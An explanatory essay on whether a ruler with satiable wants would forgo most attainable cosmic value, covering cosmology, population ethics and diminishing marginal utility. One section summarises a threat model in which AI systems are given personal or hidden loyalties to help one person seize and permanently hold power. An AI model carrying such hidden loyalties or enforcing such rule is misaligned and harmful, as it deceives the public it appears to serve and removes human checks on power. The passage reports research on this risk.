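# Rulers with limited wants and the unused resources of the cosmos

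## What is the argument that a contented ruler would forgo most attainable value?

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy, in this galaxy and others, that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. If one person or a small group gained lasting control over them, the worth of the future would depend largely on what that ruler wanted. According to one argument in the philosophy of the long-term future, such a ruler could be content, treat people well and still forgo nearly all the good those resources could have done. The argument relies on findings in cosmology, a claim about ethics and a guess about human motivation. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because it might give one person this kind of control.

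Suppose a president gains permanent control of the whole world. She gives the ten billion people she regards as her own lives of five hundred years, free of disease and drudgery, on Earth and in habitats around the Sun. She wants nothing more, for them or for herself. She lets nobody settle other stars, because she sees some risk in it and no point, so the rest of the Milky Way stays uninhabited and its starlight unused.

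Hardly anyone living there would complain. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a still better society, which they call common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion people are all free and very happy, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals suffer little. They point out that such a society could be far too small and its members might never notice, since enlarging it would not make any of them better off.

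To measure a future's value, Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at zero and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at one, and they use gambles to place other futures between them. A future is worth half as much as the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. "Attainable value" here means the value of the best feasible future.

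### The premises

The case against the president rests on five premises.

1. The resources within reach are vast compared with anything that one person, or the population of one solar system, can use.
2. Moral value grows roughly in proportion to the resources that people use well.
3. Most plausible rulers have limited wants, which a tiny share of cosmic resources would satisfy.
4. Nobody else will make good use of what the ruler does not want.
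5. The arrangement lasts, so that later generations cannot correct it.

If all five are true, the ruler gets what she wants and most attainable value never comes about.

Cosmologists can estimate the size of the resources fairly well. Moral theories disagree about whether value grows in proportion to them. On linear views, twice the resources, used equally well, give twice the value, while on bounded views value cannot rise above a fixed ceiling. The premise about limited wants is the hardest to test. The relevant questions are how soon a person runs out of uses for resources in their own life, whether concern for other people grows with their number, what rulers and the very rich have done with their resources so far, and whether cosmic wealth would bring out aims that no quantity satisfies. The last two premises depend on whether resources that a ruler ignores would stay unused, and for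 how long. Many independent owners might also waste just as much, in which case having a single ruler would make no difference.

Some people reject the third premise. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, mentions that a surprising number of readers of earlier drafts thought even a global dictatorship had a good chance of producing a mostly great future. They thought that, under the right conditions, the dictator would work out what is truly valuable, come to want it and largely bring it about. The essay replies that people today want more of the things they already like, including power, and do not behave as though they were ignorant of moral truths and eager to learn them.

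### Four traits that are easy to confuse

Descriptions of a selfish or small-minded ruler tend to conflate four traits. A want is satiable if a limited quantity of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully. A person is scope-insensitive if their response grows much less than proportionally with the number of beings affected. Self-regarding wants concern one's own life, pleasure, status or survival. Parochial wants concern only a favoured group, such as a family, nation or faith. The president has all four traits, or nearly so, but each can occur without the others.

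An egoist who wants endless copies of himself is purely self-regarding. Forethought describes nearly this case, in which a person might think 2,000 identical, blissful copies of himself exactly twice as good as 1,000. His wants have no limit and he favours no nation, so he would settle every galaxy he could reach. Whether this is a disaster depends on one's ethics. Someone who holds that only the sum of happiness matters must count every blissful copy as a gain, while someone who values variety among lives will see a great deal of waste.

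A ruler who is parochial but has none of the other traits wants as many members of his own faith as the universe can hold. He wants nothing for himself, values twice as many believers twice as much, and would never have enough of them.

An example of scope-insensitivity alone is a ruler who wants galaxy after galaxy turned into works of art, but not for glory or for her own people. She doesn't care whether a thousand beings or a trillion live to see the result. She too would use everything, though perhaps without benefiting anyone.

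That leaves the satiable ruler who is unselfish, impartial and concerned with numbers. He wants all suffering to end, wherever it occurs and whoever undergoes it, and he thinks two sufferers are exactly twice as bad as one. Once no being suffers, he has nothing left to want, even if the galaxies are empty.

Of these four, only the enemy of suffering leaves the cosmos unused, and he is the least selfish. The argument therefore depends on satiable wants, and the other traits matter only insofar as they make such wants likely. Self-regard may do so if there is a limit to what one life can absorb, and scope-insensitivity may do so if a ruler's concern for others levels off after the first few billion, but neither trait entails satiable wants. Nor does a ruler with unlimited wants guarantee a good outcome. Forethought's other examples are a person who collects galaxies just to own them and one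 who wants more and more shrines to his own image.

### How much is within reach

Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, some galaxies are too far away for anything sent from Earth ever to reach, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that an action taken here and now could affect only what lies within 16.5 billion light years, on a scale that factors out the expansion. That region holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe, and the share keeps shrinking. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the acceleration continues; Ord notes that there is some evidence against it.

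Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies in this region at 20 billion. On a linear view, an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would therefore achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, provided that nobody else would have put the remaining galaxies to extremely good use. A count of stars gives a similar answer. In *A Map of the Universe*, Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005) estimate that radio signals sent from Earth will ever pass about 2×10²¹ stars (a 2 followed by 21 zeros). They put about 200 billion of those stars in the Milky Way, or one in ten billion. The president has stopped at one star, which is a far smaller share than the whole Milky Way.

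The number of possible lives depends on what kind of lives one counts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the prospects and dangers of machine intelligence, begins with biological humans. It assumes that one star in ten has a planet that people could inhabit or make habitable, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, with each person living a century. That comes to 10¹⁶ lives per planet. The star count of Gott and colleagues, taken as an upper limit, would give 2×10²⁰ such planets and about 2×10³⁶ lives. The president's ten billion subjects would fill ten of these planets.

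Bostrom's better-known figure, 10⁵⁸ lives, is for people who exist as software. He gets there in steps:

- Self-replicating probes, moving at between 50% and 99% of the speed of light, reach as many stars as the expansion allows.
- Around each star they build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of collectors that captures most of the star's output.
- The energy runs computers that work close to the physical limit of efficiency, for as long as the star shines.
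- The computers run whole brain emulations, detailed simulations of human brains, each living 100 subjective years in a virtual world.

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the total as at least 10⁸⁵ operations. Divided among 10⁵⁸ lives, that is about 10²⁷ operations per life, or a few times 10¹⁷ per second, which is in line with common estimates of the brain's processing power.

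Bostrom regards the figure as a lower bound, since a patient civilisation could compute with far less energy once the universe has cooled. But he also assumes that there are no other civilisations in the observable universe. Readers on the forum LessWrong brought up the economist Robin Hanson's hypothesis that fast-expanding alien civilisations are common, in which case humanity would meet them long before it reached the limit set by physics. One reader proposed dividing the figure by a thousand. Another objected to the whole exercise, arguing that digital minds might be immortal, copyable or merged into swarms, and that counting them in human lifetimes gives a false impression of precision, since almost nothing is known about such minds.

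That objection is a fair criticism of the 10⁵⁸ figure, but it weakens the first premise less, because the argument depends on the ratio between what a ruler would use and what is available. Without digital minds, the president still has ten planets out of 2×10²⁰. Even if aliens reduced the number within her reach by a factor of a thousand, she would still have far less than a billionth of it.

### From delay to contentment

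*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) is the best-known statement of the idea that unused stars are a moral loss, though it deals with loss caused by delay. Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, with about 10¹³ stars. If the computers around one star can perform 10⁴² operations per second and simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷, then each century of delay in settling the region loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second.

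Bostrom thought this loss should matter not only to utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total wellbeing. The same conclusion follows for anyone who thinks a person's welfare does not count for less because many others are happy or because it lies in the future. This holds whether or not welfare includes friendship, beauty or noble character as well as pleasure. Someone who values diversity, which may grow more slowly as the population rises, must still accept a similar conclusion if a significant part of what they value adds up across people.

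From this he drew a conclusion about safety. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses almost none of the attainable value, and lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. The same arithmetic makes the argument depend heavily on the fifth premise, about duration. At Bostrom's rate, a contented dynasty that held humanity back for a thousand years and then gave way would forgo at most about a millionth of attainable value. It would forgo most of that value only if it lasted for hundreds of millions of years or did something early on that no successor could undo.

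His definition of existential risk includes both the extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any outcome that permanently and drastically curtails its potential. The president's world would therefore qualify even if all her subjects were alive and well. Later writers have shifted the meaning of "astronomical waste" in the same direction. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase usually mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion rather than of delayed expansion.

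A single paragraph of Bostrom's 2003 paper contains both the third premise and the main doubt about it. Material resources improve an individual's life less and less once basic needs are met, he wrote, and Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But advanced technology might provide new ways to turn resources into wellbeing, by expanding a person's mind or prolonging their life indefinitely, and he saw no clear reason why the benefit of using resources in these ways must fall off sharply.

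His later work relies on a distinction between resource-satiable values, which a limited quantity of resources can satisfy almost completely, and insatiable values, for which more is always better. In *Superintelligence* he remarks that the cosmic endowment is large enough to leave "plenty to go around" even after some waste. *Superintelligence 25*, another instalment of the reading group's notes, replies that this is true only for some values. If each individual gains less and less from extra resources, a person who wants the greatest total will create more individuals, so there will no longer be plenty to go around.

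The distinction makes some compromises very cheap. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine digital minds that draw far more wellbeing from a given quantity of resources than humans can, and they compare three policies: everything goes to humans, everything goes to the digital minds, or humans receive 0.01% and the digital minds 99.99%. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would find the split about 99.99% as good as their first choice. From an ordinary human standpoint it might still be 90% as good as having everything, or better, because 0.01% of cosmic resources is an enormous fortune. (Of 20 billion galaxies, it would be two million.)

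Such a bargain needs a second party. A sole ruler with satiable values could grant the 99.99% and lose almost nothing she cares about, but nobody is in a position to ask for it. Forethought therefore lists concentrated power among the obstacles to a mostly great future: the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values and can trade to advance them. The decision may also come early, because Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of settlement to capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. They warn that very few people could end up controlling these resources if the rule is first come, first served.

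### Why one person could hold control

Past dictators needed soldiers to obey, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these could refuse, desert or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do such people's work would remove this check. They describe three routes: a head of state or company could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally; someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public; or a handful of people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a seizure of power. A coup in one country would lead to control of the world only if that country's lead in AI were large enough for it to overpower or outgrow all the others. Death or quarrels among lieutenants can end a dictator's control, but a ruler with AI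 systems might have her life prolonged, or leave behind guardians that do not age and go on enforcing her instructions. AI could also drive industry to expand so fast that, on Moorhouse and MacAskill's account, settlement beyond the solar system might begin within years or decades, while the person who first took control was still alive to decide what became of it.

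## Does moral value grow in proportion to resources?

The second premise is that moral value grows roughly in proportion to the resources people use well. If it does, the president in her one solar system forgoes nearly all the possible value. If value instead rises steeply and then flattens, she may already be near the maximum, and leaving the other galaxies empty loses little. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possible relationships between resources and value, and conclude that on most plausible moral views a great future is a narrow target. Usually the target is narrow because hitting it takes vast resources. On one family of views, however, it is narrow because hitting it requires an almost complete absence of suffering, and a small realm does rather well by that standard.

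### How a future gets a number

Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future. A future scores 0.8 if having it for certain is as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. The score therefore reflects how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to exchange that future for the best one, not how happy its inhabitants are. The president's world scores 0.99 for someone who would give it up only for at least a 99% chance of the best future, and 0.01 for someone who would accept a chance as low as 1%.

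Such numbers exist only if a moral view ranks uncertain prospects consistently, as defined by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The view must rank any two prospects against each other, counting them as equal if neither is better. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C, and it must count some gamble between A and C as exactly as good as B. Its ranking of two prospects must also stay the same when both are combined with the same chance of a third. Some reasonable views fail these conditions, such as those that treat certain futures as incomparable, and Moorhouse and MacAskill set them aside. A view that meets the conditions need not be utilitarian, since a person can believe that a gamble is better than a sure thing and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

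In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session, Moorhouse warned against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value would be hollow or neutral. In his view, its joy and freedom would be real and could exceed all the good humanity has enjoyed so far.

### Straight lines

On a linear view, the value that each parcel of resources adds doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere. The best-known example is the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. Adding a second galaxy with an equally large and happy population would therefore double the value.

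In one possible future, the president's realm occupies a single star system and contains no suffering. In another, a civilisation fills every reachable star system (Moorhouse and MacAskill assume there are about 10²²), and one part in 10²² of what it produces is bad, so its suffering amounts to one star system's worth. If the civilisation uses everything else as well as possible, then on a linear view it scores almost exactly 1, while the president's realm scores about 10⁻²².

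Using resources "as well as possible" matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best uses of resources produce far more value per unit than almost all others, so a civilisation could fill the universe with free and happy people and still achieve only a small fraction of the value possible. They also suggest that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, in which case size alone would not make up for a failure in one of them. If there are five factors, each independently and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03.

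Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, is more cautious, remaining agnostic about how far the best uses of resources exceed the rest. Some people report ecstasies for which they would trade years of ordinary life, which suggests a large gap. But the intensity of many sensations grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and few people would accept a gamble with a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years and a 0.1% chance of ten supremely good ones. If the gap is modest, a universe-wide civilisation of ordinary good lives would achieve a large share of attainable value, and almost all of the president's shortfall would come from leaving resources unused.

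They mainly argue against the idea that the future will be either extremely good or nearly worthless, which would justify focusing only on preventing existential catastrophe. They reply that different groups may divide the cosmos and use their shares well or badly, so the future could achieve any fraction of attainable value. On a linear view, then, every unused galaxy counts. A ruler who let people make the best use of one galaxy in a hundred would secure 1% of attainable value, vastly more than the president does.

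But linear views have an unwelcome consequence. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia, the free and happy society of a hundred billion people, with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If a near-best future is worth about 1, common-sense utopia is worth around 10⁻²² and the gamble around 10⁻⁵, so the gamble is better by a factor of 10¹⁷. Philosophers call this willingness to sacrifice a sure good for a minute chance of a vast one fanaticism. Anyone who condemns the president on a linear view must also think it better to replace her world with a gamble that would almost certainly kill everyone in it. Forethought observes that, by common-sense standards, no future is good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for it at even a 99.9% risk of painless extinction.

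Curves that bend can avoid this. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider curves that keep getting steeper very implausible, and they think a curve that flattens without reaching a ceiling is less plausible than one with a ceiling. A logarithmic curve is an example of one that flattens without a ceiling. Suppose that each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount of value, starting from one person. The president's ten billion people are ten steps up, and settling 10²² star systems with ten billion people each would add another 22. She would score 10/32, or about 0.31, which is far from negligible, but most of the attainable value would still come from other star systems.

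### A ceiling on the value of the universe

A bounded version of utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing and gives the total a value that always rises with wellbeing but never passes a fixed limit. Because no outcome can be worth more than the limit, a small enough chance of any outcome is worth very little, however good the outcome would be.

The answer depends on what is counted in the total. The most natural choice, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, is all the good in the universe. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny portion of the whole, which may be infinite, so there are very probably vast numbers of alien civilisations. Anything that happens here therefore moves the total only a tiny distance along the curve. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance, so the last galaxy humanity settled would add almost as much value as the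 first.

The president's realm therefore scores about 10⁻²² again, and the universe-wide civilisation almost 1. Humanity's whole contribution is minute in absolute terms, but this doesn't change the scores. They depend only on proportions, because extinction is still set at 0 and the best feasible future at 1.

This reasoning works only if the curve bends slowly compared with anything humanity could add, and some curves don't. Forethought gives the hyperbolic tangent as an example of a bounded function. Far enough up that curve, each unit of good closes a fixed proportion of the remaining gap to the ceiling. If the unit were as small as a solar system, the president would close most of the gap that humanity could close, no matter how many aliens there were. But this requires the strange belief that the universe had achieved practically all its possible value before humanity arrived. If Earth's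 civilisation is the only one, a ceiling on the universe's value is simply a ceiling on the value of what humanity does.

Any such ceiling also makes the value of present choices depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, which MacAskill and Assadi find absurd.

### A ceiling on humanity's own contribution

The president's best hope is a view that ignores the rest of the universe and limits the value of the difference humanity makes. The limit has to be low. If even all the reachable galaxies together could not bring anyone close to it, value would grow nearly in proportion to resources over the whole range that matters. But someone who wants to explain why avoiding extinction matters so much for the long-term future can't set the limit too low, because then the present world would already be near it.

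Considering only the difference one makes can favor a policy with worse overall prospects, which decision theorists call a violation of stochastic dominance. Suppose there is an even chance that distant aliens enjoy 10 units of good or none. One policy adds 20 units if they have none and nothing if they have 10, so the universe's total is either 20 or 10. Another adds 9 units in either case, for a total of 9 or 19. The first policy's best outcome is better than the second's, and so is its worst. But if the value of humanity's contribution has a low ceiling, a certain 9 units can count for more than an even chance of 20, in which case considering only the difference one makes favors the second policy.

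Someone who accepts this must still decide how goods and bads combine. Let *g* be the quantity of goods, *b* the quantity of bads and *f* the bounded curve. They can subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the curve, which gives *f*(*g* − *b*), or apply the curve to each separately and then add the results, which gives *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*).

Suppose we measure goods and bads in units equivalent to one star system of happy people, with *x* units of goods scoring *f*(*x*) = 4*x*/(1 + 4*x*) and *x* units of bads scoring −*f*(*x*). One unit of goods then scores 0.8, the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use for common-sense utopia in one of their examples. Ten units of goods with one unit of bads score *f*(9), or 0.97, if we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the curve, but 0.98 − 0.80, or 0.18, if we score them separately. Five units of goods with no bads score 0.95 either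 way. The larger society with some suffering therefore ranks above the smaller one with none under the first method, and below it under the second.

The same curve gives these scores for the two futures:

| Moral view | One star system, no suffering | All 10²² star systems, one star system's worth of suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10⁻²² | almost 1 |
| Ceiling on the value of the whole universe | about 10⁻²² | almost 1 |
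| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, goods and bads summed together | 0.8 | almost 1 |
| Low ceiling on humanity's contribution, goods and bads counted separately | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When goods and bads are counted separately, the universe-wide civilisation gets nearly the full 1 for its goods, then loses 0.8 for suffering so sparse that finding it would mean searching 10²² stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a case like this to show that even bounded views make a great future hard to reach. For the president, though, it is a reason not to expand, since she has little to gain and much to lose. Her small realm would score about 0.76 even if 1% of what it produced were bad, because the view counts the absolute quantity of suffering, and a small realm has little of it. If no civilisation could spread across the universe without some suffering, the best feasible future on this view might be a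 small one, and the president would lose even less by not expanding.

Her high score depends, however, on her attending to suffering, including suffering her own people don't mind. Farming today inflicts lives of misery on tens of billions of animals every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far. A ruler who kept such farms because her subjects liked meat would be content, but she would score badly even on the view most favorable to small realms.

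Both ways of combining goods and bads have problems. If one sums them, a future with a million galaxies of horrors, exactly balanced by joys in other galaxies, becomes mostly great once a common-sense utopia appears around a single star. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this strange, since so small an addition should not lift a future from the level of extinction to near the best. Counting goods and bads separately avoids this problem but raises the question of whether badness has a limit too. If it does, then in a world already close to that limit, any amount of further torment would be worth adding for the sake of a small good.

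Forethought argues that there is no limit to how bad a future can be. It imagines a future in which all the resources of the solar system support beings in excruciating pain. Someone can leave that future as it is, or take a gamble that will either end it painlessly or make it ten times larger. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. If so, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten. On this view, a larger hell could always be twice as bad as the original, however bad the original was.

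If there is a low limit on how good things can be but no limit on how bad, and common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, then the worst that could happen across 10²² star systems is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Any probability of that outcome above one in 10²² makes humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi point out that such a view might even recommend promoting human extinction, so it can't justify making the prevention of existential catastrophe the sole priority. Someone who held it might welcome a ruler who kept everybody at home, because nobody would then create terrible societies around other stars.

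### Uncertainty between the views

Few people are sure which of these curves is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill work through an example that gives three views a probability of one third each. They use 0.0001 as a stand-in for common-sense utopia's actual score on an unbounded view, which is far smaller.

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
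| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The obvious method is to average each row. Common-sense utopia then gets (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533, so a 54% chance of the best future would be slightly better.

But this average treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on all three views, which nothing in the views themselves supports. Each column would still rank gambles correctly if every number in it were multiplied by a thousand, so to average across columns, one has to decide how a unit in one compares with a unit in another. Setting the gap between the worst and the best future equal on all three views instead lowers the score of common-sense utopia to about 0.40. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to both scales because they depend on the size of the reachable universe. In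 the 1920s astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using either scale would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight, even though the discovery meant that more was at stake on that view.

They also try to find a common scale by comparing the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both count suffering in strict proportion to its quantity, so the worst future should be equally bad on each. Multiplying the unbounded column by 10,000 makes the two values equal, and puts common-sense utopia at 1 and the best future at 10,000. The two bounded views agree about good futures, so their columns don't change. The average is now about 3,334 for the best future and about 0.87 for common-sense utopia. On a scale from extinction to the best future, common-sense utopia falls from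 0.53 to 0.00026, even though the probability given to each view is the same as before.

The choice of scale also affects which policy ranks higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two policies. The cautious one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst feasible future and a near-best future counts as the best, simple averaging gives the cautious policy 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, which is far worse than extinction. The pairwise scale ranks the ambitious policy higher, at about 1,667 to the cautious policy's 167. A third approach, which equalises how widely outcomes vary in value on each view, puts the cautious policy slightly ahead.

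Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that, on the most reasonable scales, the unbounded view should count for more than its one-third share when all the options are better than extinction. This strengthens the case against the contented ruler, but it also reintroduces the problem of fanaticism. Forethought raises this problem for views about how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. If a view gets more weight because the stakes are higher if it is true, then a more extreme view that is a hundred times less likely but has a thousand times the stakes gets even more weight, and so on without end.

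The conclusion about the president depends less on the method than the spread of numbers suggests. Even under simple averaging, the method most favorable to a small realm, nearly half of attainable value is missing. Anyone who gives a linear view a probability of one third has to regard the empty galaxies as a serious loss. Whether that loss is about half of attainable value or nearly all of it depends on a choice of scale that philosophers have not agreed on.

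### When variety is what counts

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a curve that flattens for a different reason. MacAskill published it in April as a first draft of ideas he is developing with Christian Tarsney. It starts from a result he finds hard to accept. If everyone in a world full of very different people with excellent lives were raised to the level of the happiest, the world would surely be better. If everyone were then replaced with copies of that happiest person, the same number of people would be at each level of welfare, so by a principle that most theories accept, the new world would be just as good. A world full of copies of one person would therefore be better than the original, varied world. A future civilisation with software minds could make such copies.

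To avoid this, MacAskill imagines all possible kinds of experience as a dark landscape, with similar kinds close together. A good experience lights up its own spot and a small area around it. Further experiences of nearly the same kind add less and less light, and no spot can exceed a fixed brightness. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

A toy version has a grid of nine squares. A square that receives welfare *x* has brightness *x*/(*x* + 1), which never quite reaches 1. A world with every kind of good experience can approach a value of 9. Copies of a single kind light at most six squares, so their value stays below 6 however many there are. In the full theory, each kind lights a far smaller share of the landscape, so an egoist who filled every galaxy with blissful copies of himself would achieve almost nothing.

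MacAskill doesn't apply the view to unused galaxies, but two of his illustrative figures allow a rough calculation. He suggests that the landscape might contain at least trillions of trillions of kinds of experience (10²⁴), and that bringing one kind more than halfway to its maximum might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies (10³⁶). Gott and colleagues' star count, taken as an upper limit, would allow at most about 2×10³⁶ biological human lives of a century each, or about 6×10⁴⁵ experiences if each second of a life counts as one. Spread evenly over the landscape, that is fewer than 10²² experiences of each kind. This is so far below 10³⁶ that it lies on the nearly straight part of the curve, so new kinds of lives around other stars would add value almost in proportion to their number, and the president would again forgo nearly all the possible value.

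The answer changes if the settlers are software. Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives would provide about 3×10⁴³ experiences of each kind, far beyond the halfway mark. Several hundred of the 20 billion galaxies would be enough to reach that mark, and most of the rest could go unused with little further loss of value. A single solar system would still fall far short. MacAskill's two figures are illustrative, and different ones would shift by many orders of magnitude the point at which more galaxies become unnecessary.

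Subtracting bad experiences from good ones in this way resembles the separate counting that favours a small realm. Here, though, the maximum is so high that one star system's worth of suffering would hardly affect the score of a varied civilisation spread across the universe. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, then once there is enough suffering of some kind, adding vastly more of it barely lowers the score, and a trivial new pleasure could outweigh the addition. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against the view. If bad experiences don't saturate, fanaticism returns as an overriding concern to prevent the worst outcomes.

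One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why brightness should have a maximum, when a logarithm would also give diminishing returns. Another pointed out that moving from copies to variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. Others objected that the value of helping someone here would depend on what happens in distant galaxies. This last objection is especially serious in an infinite universe, because every kind of experience may already exist there in infinite numbers. Forethought's draft concedes that our universe may well be like this. Leaving a galaxy unused would then lose no value or, on the version MacAskill prefers, an infinitesimal amount.

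### Moral views on which disuse is no loss

Many people would reject an assumption shared by every view so far, that good lives around other stars are an improvement, at least up to a point. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, raises the question of whether creating more people with good lives makes the world better. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The people who might have lived in other galaxies never exist, so their absence makes nobody worse off. On these views, the president has at most wronged those of her subjects who wanted to leave. Knutsson (2024) likewise rejects what he calls a story about population ethics, in which it is paramount, all things considered, to ensure that enormous numbers of happy beings exist in the future.

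Strict negative utilitarianism goes further by counting only the reduction of suffering, so nothing can be better than a universe without suffering. Painless extinction is then already as good as any possible future, unless humanity could relieve suffering elsewhere, so there is no gap between extinction and the best feasible future for the president to close. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if a view sets no limit on how bad things can be, gradually lowering its limit on how good they can be leads to roughly this position.

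They also describe environmentalist and suffering-focused outlooks that would consider settling other star systems a moral catastrophe, however those systems were divided. On these views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as an eternal nature preserve. Such a conservationist would see the president as its guardian, and would object to the universe-wide civilisation even if nobody in it suffered. But anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces would conclude that the preserve gives up most of the value that was possible.

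Another outlook is close to the president's. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a person who is insensitive to scale and would regard the future as great as long as their own part of the world is as they want it and the rest contains nothing morally repugnant. Empty galaxies meet the second condition. Moorhouse thinks this position is coherent and not doomed, though it may be less tenable than it first appears.

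## How soon does a person run out of uses for resources in their own life?

The president stops at one solar system because she thinks nothing beyond it would improve her life. The third premise assumes that most rulers would think much the same. Economists' standard formula for how quickly extra resources lose value to a person can measure what she would give up. The result depends heavily on one parameter, which researchers have estimated only for people with fairly ordinary incomes.

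### A formula for diminishing returns

Marginal utility is the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of resources. In the usual formula, each 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about η percent, where η (eta) is a constant. If someone's consumption rises tenfold, an extra dollar gives them a tenth as much satisfaction as before if η is 1, and a hundredth as much if η is 2.

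Let *x* be a person's consumption as a multiple of some baseline, such as a comfortable income today. Their gain in utility over the baseline is

*u*(*x*) = (1 − *x*^(1−η)) / (η − 1), or log *x* if η = 1.

When η is above 1, the term *x*^(1−η) shrinks towards zero as *x* grows, so utility approaches a ceiling of 1/(η − 1). At *x* times the baseline, the person has covered a fraction 1 − *x*^(1−η) of the distance to it. Covering 99% of that distance takes *x* = 100^(1/(η−1)). When η is 1, there is no ceiling, and every tenfold increase in *x* adds the same amount of utility. When η is below 1, each tenfold increase adds more than the one before.

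| η | Multiple of baseline that covers 90% of the distance | Multiple that covers 99% | Distance still left for someone with the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | about 2×10⁻²³ |
| 1.5 | 100 | 10,000 | about 5×10⁻¹² |
| 1.26 | about 7,000 | about 50 million | about one millionth |
| 1.1 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | about half a percent |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The last column is a rough calculation based on consumption of $50,000 a year as the baseline and current world output of about $100 trillion a year. The Sun gives off some 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If output grew in proportion to energy use, a ruler who harnessed all of the Sun's energy and kept all the output for herself would consume about 4×10²² times the baseline.

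Even at η = 1.1, a quarter of one percent of the Sun's output would bring her 99% of the way to the ceiling. The curve never turns down, so she would still accept another galaxy if it came free and without danger, but she would risk less for it as she nears the ceiling. At η = 1.26, she would turn down all the other stars if taking them carried much more than a one-in-a-million risk of returning her to $50,000 a year.

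At η = 1, by contrast, she would have good reason to go after other stars. The Sun's output would put her between 22 and 23 tenfold steps above the baseline, and the 10²² star systems within reach would add another 22, so they would be worth about as much to her as everything she already had.

### Estimates from ordinary incomes

The premise therefore depends partly on whether η is above 1, and by how much. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, tried to estimate η from how reported happiness rises with household income. They used about 212,000 responses to six surveys, which together covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 10, controlled for age, sex, education, marital status, employment, country and year, and looked for the value of η that best fitted the data.

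The six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). This interval is narrow for most purposes, such as setting taxes, but wide for this one, because a person covers 99% of the distance to the ceiling with about 250,000 times the baseline at 1.37 and about three trillion times the baseline at 1.16. Individually, four of the six surveys do not rule out a value of 1, at which there is no ceiling.

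The evidence for a ceiling on utility is a slight bend in a curve. Suppose someone's income rises tenfold in two equal steps, each multiplying it by about 3.2. The first step brings 50% of the total gain in utility if η is 1, and 57% if η is 1.26. The formula's implications for a ruler who controls a star all come from extending that small difference far beyond the data.

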